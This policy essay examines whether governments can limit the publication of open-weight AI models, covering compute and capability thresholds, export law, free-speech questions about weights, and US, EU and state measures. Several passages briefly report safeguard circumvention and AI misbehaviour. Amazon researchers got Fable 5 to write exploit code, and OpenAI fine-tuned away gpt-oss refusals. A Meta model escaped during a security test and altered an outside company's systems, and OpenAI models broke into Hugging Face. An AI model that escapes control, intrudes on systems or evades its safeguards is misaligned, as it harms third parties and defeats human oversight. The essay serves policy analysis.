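Published weights were exempt. The bureau knew of no open model above the threshold, and it judged that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks for the time being, citing small groups researching AI safety and small companies building translation software. An American company would therefore have needed a licence to send a closed model's weights to one data centre in Brazil, but not to publish them for the whole world. The text reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) includes a clause in the security conditions for approved data centres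 confirming that those conditions did not prevent intentional publication.

The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the strongest open one. The bureau reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when a better one was free to download. It applied this exemption using training compute. A closed model was exempt if it was trained with fewer operations than the most efficient published methods would need to train a model as capable as the best open one. The effective threshold was therefore that number or 10^26 operations, whichever was larger.

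A foreign developer could have narrowed the American rule by publishing a strong enough open model, because the threshold depended on the best open model regardless of who had published it. If a Chinese company had released one that took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to match, the threshold would have tripled, and American closed models between 10^26 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP would no longer have been covered. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes the exemption as letting the scale "float upwards". The threshold could not fall, because the rule specified that better algorithms should not reduce P.

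A foreign release could have narrowed the rule in another way. A company could train a published model further and keep the resulting weights private without coming under the control, as long as the added training used no more than 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP or a quarter of P, whichever was higher. This limit would also have grown with P. Even its minimum was most of the compute needed to train our example model from scratch.

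Because the exemption was based on compute rather than capability, it didn't quite serve its purpose. The bureau believed that closed developers had secret methods that got more capability from the same compute. A closed model trained with such methods could have outperformed every open model and still been exempt because it used fewer than P operations. The exemption could also have missed closed models that were weaker than the best open ones. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, reports that even sceptics put Kimi K3 "pretty much on par" with the best public models of early 2026. If the rule had still been in force, K3's release would have raised the threshold only if matching it by published methods took more than 10^26 FLOP. Otherwise, an older closed model that was weaker than K3 but had used more compute could still have needed a licence.

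None of this was tried. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it was rescinding the rule. It argued that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. None of these reasons concerned the treatment of open weights. Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler told officials not to enforce the rule, and the bureau promised a formal repeal and a replacement. When the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, its directive named them, as Khawam describes, rather than relying on a general threshold.

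### Ranking open models against others

The AI Diffusion Rule used a ranking to decide which closed models to exempt. A law could also use a ranking to decide which open models to forbid, for example by requiring open models to trail closed ones by a minimum time or a minimum difference in capability. The limit would adjust as models improved, so nobody would have to predict the rate of algorithmic progress.

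But a developer could not know at the start of training whether it could publish the model, because that would depend on what its rivals released in the meantime. A company with the leading closed model could even delay an open competitor by holding back its own next release. A ranking also does not measure danger, so it would block a harmless open model that came too close to a harmless closed one.

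Lawmakers would also have to decide whether domestic developers could match the strongest open model available anywhere. If they could, developers in a non-cooperating country would in effect set the limit. If they couldn't, the law would stop domestic developers from publishing some models that were weaker than ones anyone could already download.

### Testing for dangerous capability

A capability test measures the danger directly. A law could, for example, ban publishing any model that can complete a specified simulated cyberattack without help. Such a limit doesn't weaken as training becomes more efficient, and it doesn't restrict large models that lack the dangerous capability. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the researcher Sara Hooker, who considers fixed compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between compute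 and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use capability thresholds in their own safety policies to decide when a model needs stronger protection.

No one can test a model until the developer has already paid to train it and has a strong interest in its passing. The problem is worse with foreign models. A regulator can test one without permission once its weights are public, but by then the result can't stop the release.

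Testers of an open model also have to estimate what it could do after other people have changed it. Tse and colleagues list several kinds of modification, including fine-tuning, merging with other models and removing parts of the network, and argue that a developer has to consider the whole range of versions that might result. Ordinary tests of the original model give only a lower bound on what the worst of those versions could do.

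Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to test the worst case by acting as a well-equipped attacker. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, then to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For this they used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, with the same software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. They ran the modified model at its highest reasoning setting and kept its weights private. It still did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model, which OpenAI had judged below its threshold for high risk, and this result helped persuade OpenAI to publish.

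This is much stronger evidence than a test of the original model would have been, but few others could produce it. Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release, and they find little infrastructure for running them. A regulator without OpenAI's software and staff might draw out less of a model's capability than a skilled attacker would. The attacker would also need relatively little compute. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for initial training, or less than 3 × 10^23 FLOP for our example model.

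A law that relied on capability tests would therefore have to specify what kind of attacker the testers simulate, including how much compute they may spend on fine-tuning, what data and tools they get, and how many attempts they may make. It would also have to require that models test far enough below the ceiling to leave room for whatever capability later modifications could add, including by methods invented after the release. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how large that margin should be. Casper and colleagues point to cases in which fine-tuning on a few examples, or letting a model reason in repeated steps, raised its performance well above what its developer had advertised. They consider such hidden capability poorly understood.

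A law could combine a compute threshold with capability tests. Developers would have to submit any model trained with more compute than the threshold for testing, and the results would determine whether they could publish it. Legislators could set the threshold low, at 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP, because a harmless model above it would have to be tested but could still be published. They would need to lower the threshold regularly, because a model that reached a dangerous ability with less compute would not have to be tested.

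## Whether cooperating countries can bind their own developers

A test for dangerous models is of little use to a government that cannot legally stop developers from publishing them. Among the countries that might cooperate, the United States is the hardest case because its export law exempts published technology and its constitution protects most publication.

### The exemption for published technology

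The main American export controls, the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations, do not cover published material. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* defines this as unclassified technology or software that anyone can obtain "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". SLAC's *Publicly Available*, guidance from a national laboratory at Stanford, lists posting on a public website as one way to publish.

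The exemption has no upper limit on capability, and developers can use it without asking permission. The AI Diffusion Rule kept it for open weights even while controlling closed ones. The exemption has a practical basis, because foreigners can read a public website as easily as Americans can, and a constitutional one, because requiring a licence to publish looks a lot like censorship.

Commerce can narrow the exemption, though, and has done so for gun files. In 2013 a Texas group called Defense Distributed posted files for printing a plastic pistol. The State Department told the group to take them down, but people had already downloaded them about 100,000 times. After years of litigation, Commerce took over control of such files in 2020 and wrote an exception into section 734.7. Files ready for a 3D printer or machine tool to make a firearm now stay under export control even when someone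 posts them online, but the exception has not removed the old files from the internet. Commerce could quickly write a similar exception for model weights above some threshold, because export law frees it from the usual duty to consult the public first.

### The encryption precedent

The United States has tried once before to keep publishable software below a fixed level of strength. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. In the early 1990s the State Department classed strong encryption as a munition. American companies could generally export mass-market software with keys of at most 40 bits, while domestic customers could use 128-bit keys, which allow about 3 × 10^26 times as many possibilities. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a computer scientist in France, broke a message from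 the export version of Netscape's browser in eight days with about 120 machines.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, challenged the controls in court. According to an essay in Lawfare, he had written an encryption algorithm called Snuffle and wanted to share it, but the State Department refused permission for both the source code (the program as a person writes it) and the academic paper describing it. The district court held that both were speech, so requiring a licence to publish them was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak.

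*Bernstein v. United States* is a weaker precedent than people often assume. In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in California ruled, by two votes to one, that the export licensing rules for encryption source code violated the First Amendment. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, and that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, with no firm deadline and no court review. It did not hold that all software is speech. A few months later the full court decided to rehear the case, which meant the panel's ruling no longer counted as precedent. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, and the case ended in 2003 without a final answer from the appeals court.

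Strong encryption had been spreading despite the controls. Phil Zimmermann's PGP, a free program for encrypting email, reached other countries soon after its release in 1991. The controls covered software but not printed books, so in 1997 PGP's developers printed the source code of a new version on more than 6,000 pages. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

Foreign programmers were also writing strong encryption. To keep this from being used as an argument against the export controls, President Clinton declared in a November 1996 executive order that exports could harm national security even where comparable products existed abroad, and that courts could not review the point. The order also moved most of the controls to the Commerce Department. American companies took the argument to Congress and the White House rather than the courts. In 1999 *Growing Development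 of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations*, a George Washington University survey, counted 805 products from 35 countries. The same year the American company RSA opened a subsidiary in Australia, hired two programmers who had written a widely used encryption library there, and sold strong encryption from there, outside the US controls.

The rules of January 2000 let companies export retail encryption products with keys of any length to most countries after a technical review. Anyone could post encryption source code publicly after sending the government a copy or the web address. Foreign competition, the risk of losing in court and industry lobbying all added pressure to loosen the rules in those months, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

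This history supports the argument that a limit fails when other countries do not apply it, but less strongly than it first seems to. The mathematics of strong encryption was public, and a good programmer in any of 35 countries could turn it into a product. A leading AI model needs a large number of advanced chips, so the foreign supply comes from far fewer companies. The encryption controls also had an effect for most of a decade, despite PGP. Anyone who wanted strong encryption could get it, but many people outside the United States used the 40-bit version that came with their browser.

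A developer might avoid a limit by moving work abroad, as RSA did with encryption through its Australian subsidiary. The Commerce Department could make this harder for a finished model than it was for encryption, because sending unpublished weights to a foreign office is an export. It would have a harder time stopping a company from training its next model abroad.

### Whether weights are speech

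The main reason to doubt that Bernstein's victory in the lower courts extends to weights is that people neither write nor read them. Volunteers could scan PGP from paper because people had written its code and could read it. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would fill 560 million pages at 5,000 numbers a page, and a mathematician who read them all would learn almost nothing about what the model does.

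*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the US First Amendment's protection of free speech likely covers the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. A Lawfare essay on *Bernstein* argues that there is no general right to distribute weights. A second Lawfare essay argues the opposite, that language models model expressive activity and so have a claim to be "pure speech" themselves. If courts accepted that claim, they would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling reason for a restriction and choose the narrowest one that works.

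Some of this dispute arose over SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* called the free-speech objection to the bill "quite weak", though its writers disagreed about whether the bill was a good idea. In October 2026 it was still unclear whether weights are speech, according to *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026).

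A government could win in court even if model weights are speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order forbidding a hackers' magazine to post it. The court reasoned that the order was aimed at what the program did rather than at any idea it expressed. A ban on weights that can carry out a cyberattack has a similar justification.

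A restriction on open release could also lose in court because it is badly drafted. Mark and Scher classify such a restriction as an administrative prior restraint, and Vagle advises building First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme for weights, whether or not courts require them. The faults the Bernstein panel found in the encryption rules suggest that those protections would be published criteria, a deadline for the decision and quick access to a judge. A law with a stated compute threshold or a defined capability test would be easier to defend than a minister's letter about one company's model.

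### The June 2026 order

Commerce sent such a letter in June 2026 about two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. The administration had reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter telling Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model, including those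 in the United States and on its own staff. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a power to require licences where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce had never used either power to require a licence for every foreigner. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software over the internet, without giving them a copy, was not an export. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill then before Congress, would have given Commerce authority over remote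 access, which suggests that its sponsors thought Commerce lacked that authority.

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the federal government on 23 June. It had built its platform on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. Legion asked the court to strike down the order, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers. In its complaint, it described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*).

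Commerce began easing the controls three days later, when a second letter let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the number of these partners at more than 100 companies and agencies. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. No court had decided whether the order was lawful.

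Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also refused more harmless requests. The company also promised to give government testers early access to future models that surpass existing ones in areas relevant to national security.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary", because Commerce had no formal testing process or agreed threshold for what made a model too dangerous. Anthropic's own checks support that view, since every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including its small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the incident, but if its checks were right, the order withheld from foreigners something they could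 get from a weaker model.

The order also gave foreign competitors a selling point. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the following day under a licence that lets anyone use it, and promoted it as free of borders. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) treats the release as a response to the order. Only the timing and marketing could have been a response, because training such a model takes much longer than a day.

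The order had faults, but Anthropic obeyed it the day it arrived. Commerce had to deal with only one company, which controlled every copy the public could use and could turn them all off at once. Once it had a fix, Anthropic could also deliver it to every user at once.

If Commerce had sent the same letter to an American company that had published its weights a month earlier, the company could have replied that the regulations don't cover published software. If it had chosen to comply, it could have deleted its own copy and asked Hugging Face to do the same, but it could not have switched off copies on other people's computers, as Microsoft found with WizardLM 2. Adding a new classifier would not have affected the people Commerce was worried about either.

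A letter sent before publication would be more likely to succeed. Weights that a company still keeps private are not yet published, and giving someone a file is closer to an ordinary export than letting them use a chatbot is. The company would probably answer that the regulations stop covering the file once it is posted, so Commerce has nothing to license. Commerce would be safer if it first amended section 734.7, as it did for gun files. Its latest rule on remote access, issued on 16 November 2026, concerns computing power rather than weights. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes controls on advanced chips and on some foreign data centres that rent out access to those chips.

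### What current law asks of open-weight developers

The laws in force mostly require developers to disclose what they are doing. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report on each new model at release and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days.

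The statute does not exempt open-weight developers. Its definition of deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy, which covers publishing weights. But a developer that has written its framework, followed it and reported honestly may publish the weights of any model. The framework must describe how the developer protects its unreleased weights from theft, but the statute does not prevent the developer from releasing them at any time.

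New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) lists a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 came closer than any other state's law to a power to stop publication, because it would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and the legislature then agreed to replace it with a text close to California's.

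Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor could find that a company had broken its own promises about open releases, which gives those promises more weight, but the company decides what to promise.

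The EU AI Act imposes fewer duties on open models than on closed ones, unless the open models are powerful. Anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU must give technical documentation to regulators and to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, is exempt from the documentation duties but not from the other two.

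The developer loses this exemption if its model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, as the developer of a closed model must. The earlier example model, which took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, is at three times this threshold but well under California's.

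Under Article 93 of the Act, the European Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, a power that the American states lack. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. If it knew about a dangerous model before its release, it could in principle keep the weights off the European market, but a recall would have little effect once the weights were public.

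The people who modify open models mostly escape the Act's duties for model developers. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who changes a model takes on those duties only after using about a third as much compute as the original training. Fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals takes far less. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the EU's main package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus. It was mostly about delaying the rules for high-risk uses of AI, and the Commission did not propose changing the open-source exemption or the conditions for losing it.

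The US federal government relies on a voluntary scheme. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invited developers to submit new models before release for a review of the models' hacking ability, and expressly avoided creating a licence. MacCarthy reports that the scheme apparently leaves out open-weight models, in part because of a campaign by Nvidia and a new association of smaller technology companies. Nvidia and the association were responding to officials who had suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models. The scheme's scope remains uncertain because the administration had not published the framework when Conner (2026) examined it in October in *The Many Open Questions*.

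If the reported exclusion is real, it is hard to justify on safety grounds. MacCarthy points to Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got onto the internet during a security test and altered an outside company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the exclusion, the government would review a model like 1.1, which Meta can switch off, but not 1.2, even though Meta could not recall the weights once they were published.

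### The AI Kill Switch Act and other bills

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face. According to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the bill would require developers to be able to stop a model's operations, cut off users, suspend risky accounts and shut the system down completely. The Department of Homeland Security could order a developer to take any of these steps, or to slow a model down, if the model could cause catastrophic harm. Ignoring a shutdown order could cost the developer up to $20 million a day.

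None of these measures works on a downloaded copy of an open model. If the department ordered a complete shutdown, the developer could close its own hosted version, but anyone with the weights could keep running the model.

The effect on open developers depends on which copies of a model the shutdown duty covers. If a developer must be able to shut down every copy, it cannot legally publish weights, so the bill in effect bans large open releases. If the duty covers only copies the developer controls, publishing is legal, but the developer cannot shut down the copies other people run. California's legislature faced the same choice with SB 1047 and limited its shutdown requirement to models under the developer's control.

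Many open-weight developers might fall outside the bill. It would generally apply to systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop and whose developers earn at least $500 million a year from them. A company that gives its model away may not earn that much from it, however capable the model is.

Another proposal would limit what the states can do. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of a Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), large developers would have to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. For three years, states could regulate how people use AI but not how developers build it. A state law against publishing powerful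 weights would probably be barred, so the draft could take that power from the states without giving it to the federal government.

The bill that comes closest to requiring permission for release is the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, from Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Bernie Sanders (Steptoe, *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker*, 2026). It would halt the building of AI data centres until Congress passed other laws, including one under which the government reviews and approves AI products before release. As of early August, the bill had only been introduced.

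### Having the power and using it

Cooperating countries could bind the developers inside them. The EU has the power to restrict models on its market. In the US, Congress could pass a licensing law, or the Commerce Department could try to reach the same result by amending its regulations, though either would face a free-speech challenge with an uncertain outcome. No Western government is known to have ordered a developer not to publish a model's weights, so no developer has tested such an order in court or moved abroad to escape one.

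The June order shows that the American government will act against a model it fears, within days and on doubtful authority. Pressure to give way also built quickly, as customers lost a service they were paying for, one of them sued, and competitors abroad took advantage of the interruption. An order against an unpublished open model would cause less disruption because nobody would depend on it yet. But the companies that defend open weights have already won one campaign in Washington, and they could easily argue against such an order if a comparable Chinese model were available to download.

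Acting in time would be even harder. Commerce acted against Fable 5 three days after its release, based on a report from outside researchers, and could still withdraw the model from everyone. Three days would be too late for an open model, and the federal review that could give an earlier warning apparently does not cover open-weight models.

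## Whether cooperating countries can keep foreign open models out

A government that stops its own developers from publishing a model still has to deal with comparable weights from abroad. Premise 4 of the argument for failure holds that the government cannot keep those weights from the people the limit was meant to stop. MacCarthy replies that the main download sites and cloud hosts are subject to American law.

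Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where officials spent much of 2026 looking for ways to discourage the use of Chinese open models. They worried mainly about dependence on China and about Chinese companies distilling American models. They were not enforcing a ceiling on capability, and American developers remained free to publish open models. But a government that wanted to enforce one against foreign models would have to use much the same tools.

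### How much use there is to restrict

In April 2026 two committees of the House of Representatives began investigating American companies that build products on Chinese open models. One question was whether companies had to choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). The committees published their findings on 20 November.

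Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) relays the finding that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading site for open models. The Chinese share of use in the United States could be higher or lower, because the site has users worldwide and many downloads never become products. According to ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, the three most used models in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese.

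The committees looked closely at three companies. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The food delivery company DoorDash had used 25 families of Chinese models, spending at least $5,000 on computing for each. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a model from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer recognised the Moonshot model.

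Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing and had no contracts with them. Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) points out that spending figures can therefore be a poor measure of how widely companies use the technology. Airbnb told Reuters that its AI work runs "overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models", which may well be true but would be hard for an outsider to check. The two chairmen add in the foreword to the report, which the House Homeland Security Committee hosts, that companies can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. Anyone enforcing a restriction would often have to rely on companies to report their own use of foreign models.

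### Download sites and cloud hosts

Hugging Face is an American company, so Congress could forbid it to distribute models above a capability ceiling. A 2024 law against TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, is a partial precedent. It threatened app stores and hosting companies with fines for carrying the app but did not penalize users, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. But the Court relied on the Chinese government's potential access to users' data, and a downloaded model running on an American server need not send any data to China. A law against distributing weights would need another justification, such as the model's capabilities.

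A rule for download sites would deter people who want an easy download, but it wouldn't stop those who already have the file or are willing to look elsewhere, such as on ModelScope, a similar site that Alibaba runs in China. The rule would also have to apply from the moment of release, because people copied WizardLM 2 during the few hours it was online.

Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes testing all AI models for dangerous abilities and allowing only those that pass onto the American market. China already requires developers to satisfy the Cyberspace Administration before offering a model to the public, though it screens for political content. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, but Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* pointed out that the United States had no detailed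 safety standards for its own models at the time. People could also download a Chinese model from foreign sites while American testers were still examining it.

Cloud hosts matter most for the largest models, which few people have the hardware to run. Some hosts run a model themselves and sell access to it, so they know which model they are offering and could easily obey an order to stop. Others rent out machines on which customers load their own files. These hosts would have to inspect what their customers run to enforce a ban, and a customer could disguise a banned model by renaming or fine-tuning it.

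A ban on hosting could also make misuse harder to detect. A company that hosts Kimi K3 can screen customers' requests and cut off abusers, which restores some of the control that Moonshot gave up by publishing the weights. If that company had to withdraw the model, some customers would run it on machines that nobody monitors. A government concerned about misuse might do better to let companies host powerful open models and require them to monitor use.

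### Business users and import law

In January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released R1, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of AI technology and intellectual property developed in China. Wilful violators could have faced up to 20 years in prison. The bill made no exception for individuals, so if it had passed, an American who downloaded R1 at home might have been committing a crime. Congress did not pass it, and it would have been very hard to enforce against people who downloaded models privately.

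Officials returned to the idea in July 2026. On 8 July Engadget relayed a CNBC report that the government wanted to restrict corporate use of Chinese models, which companies were adopting to cut costs. More options emerged after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. Just Security lists an emergency declaration restricting transactions that involve Chinese models, warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators, and what it calls the "puzzling idea" of using export controls to limit imports.

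An emergency declaration would rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president block dealings with foreigners but exempts "informational materials". In 2020 two federal courts relied on that exemption to stop the first Trump administration from using the act against TikTok. No court has decided whether model weights are informational materials, so a ban under the act could fail on this point alone.

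Trade law has a gap too. Just Security argues that when a Chinese company copies an American developer's technology, the developer should complain to the International Trade Commission, which can keep infringing goods out of the country. But in 2015 a federal appeals court held that the commission's power covers physical articles, not data sent over the internet. The case concerned digital models of teeth sent from Pakistan to a Texas company, which printed them to make dental aligners. Downloaded weights would probably fall outside the commission's power for the same reason.

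By November the administration was considering a milder measure. The Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to ChinaTechNews. The aim was to embarrass companies into switching without imposing a new restriction that could anger industry or Beijing. But a company can't disclose a Chinese model it doesn't know it is using, and companies that used Composer 2 in its first days had no way of knowing that it was derived from a Moonshot model.

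### Sanctions lists

The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts exports by naming foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply. It does not forbid anyone to use what those organisations publish. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the department considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories to the list in 2025, but overstates the effect in saying this would effectively block American access to their technology.

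A listing may make it harder for a developer to buy the American chips it needs for its next model, but it doesn't stop people from using the models already published. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, has been on the list since January 2025. Hugging Face could still run Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in of July 2026, and anyone can now download GLM-5.3, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology considers the most capable open model for hacking to date.

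The Treasury has a stronger list, which forbids Americans to do business with the people and companies on it. Bessent said in July that the government could sanction Chinese AI companies found to have stolen American technology. Such sanctions would stop an American cloud company from paying Moonshot for a commercial licence. They may not stop downloads of open models, which involve no payment to the developer or contact with it. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that as of mid-October the government had put no company on the Entity List over distillation.

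### Government purchasing

The federal bans in force are narrow. The defence authorisation act that President Trump signed in December 2025 requires the Pentagon to exclude and remove AI developed by DeepSeek or by High Flyer, the hedge fund behind it. On 24 July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove those they had, though it did not publish the order until October. The order also covers other companies' products developed with DeepSeek's technology (Bot Mutiny, *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI*, 2026), but it leaves out national security systems, and agencies can ask for exceptions. Private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026).

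The order uses a 2018 law on the security of federal supply chains. Under that law, a council of officials reviews a supplier, and three agencies then decide on exclusions, each for its own part of the government (Inside Government Contracts, *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act*, 2025). The department's stated reasons were that DeepSeek's servers are in China and that Chinese authorities could gain access to sensitive American data. Those reasons apply much more to DeepSeek's chatbot than to a copy of its weights on an agency's own server. China's foreign ministry called the ban an "overstretching of the concept of national security" (Chan, *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban*, 2026).

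Because the order names a single company, civilian agencies can still use other Chinese models. Reuters found in September that a federal website was using one from Alibaba to help people search proposed regulations. The China FIREWALL Act, which two House members introduced on 1 October, would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them. The Senate's draft of the next defence act would extend the Pentagon's ban to models from ten Chinese developers and to any "derivative", meaning a model substantially built from one of theirs by methods such as fine-tuning, distillation or merging. Zhou expects such rules to discourage the use of Chinese models outside government too. A software company that sells to both the Pentagon and private customers may drop Chinese models altogether to avoid maintaining two versions of its product.

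The House committees' report recommends restrictions of the same kind. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, describes 12 recommendations, including a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. The bar would not cover Airbnb's customer service. The committees also want a standard for recording where a model came from, and an "AI bill of materials" that would tell a buyer which models are inside a product. Without something like these records, an agency could not reliably obey a ban on derivatives.

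Outside government work, no federal rule in force bars American companies from downloading, hosting or using Chinese open models. Reuters reported on 18 November that officials had "stopped short" of restricting or punishing Chinese AI companies. This apparently referred to measures aimed at the wider market, since the DeepSeek order had already been public for a month.

### Three holders of the same file

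Suppose three organisations have each downloaded the same Chinese model, which is above an American ceiling. The first is a criminal group abroad that uses it to break into companies. The second is a private American hospital that runs it on its own servers to summarise patients' notes. The third is an American cloud host that sells access to it. The table shows how each measure would affect them.

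| Measure | Criminal group abroad | Hospital | Cloud host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download sites must remove the model | Keeps its copy | Keeps its copy | Keeps its copy |
| Hosts may not offer the model | Unaffected, unless it rents from an American host | Unaffected | Must stop |
| Businesses may not use the model | Unaffected | Must stop | Must stop, and loses its business customers |
| No further imports | Unaffected | Cannot lawfully get the next version | Cannot lawfully get the next version |
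| Businesses must disclose use | Unaffected | Must tell the public | Must tell the public |
| Developer goes on the Entity List | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Federal agencies may not buy or use the model | Unaffected | Unaffected, unless it does federal contract work | Loses federal customers for this model |

Only the hosting rule might hinder the criminals, and they could avoid it by renting from a host in another country or buying their own machines. The hospital, however, has to change its behaviour under several of the measures. Under the committees' proposals, it might also have to stop using the model for sensitive tasks, because American policy treats health care as critical infrastructure.

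South Korea's government restricted DeepSeek on its own computers in February 2025 because it feared information leaks. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of the country's largest banks. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. The restriction on government computers was not meant to prevent such an attack and could not have done so.

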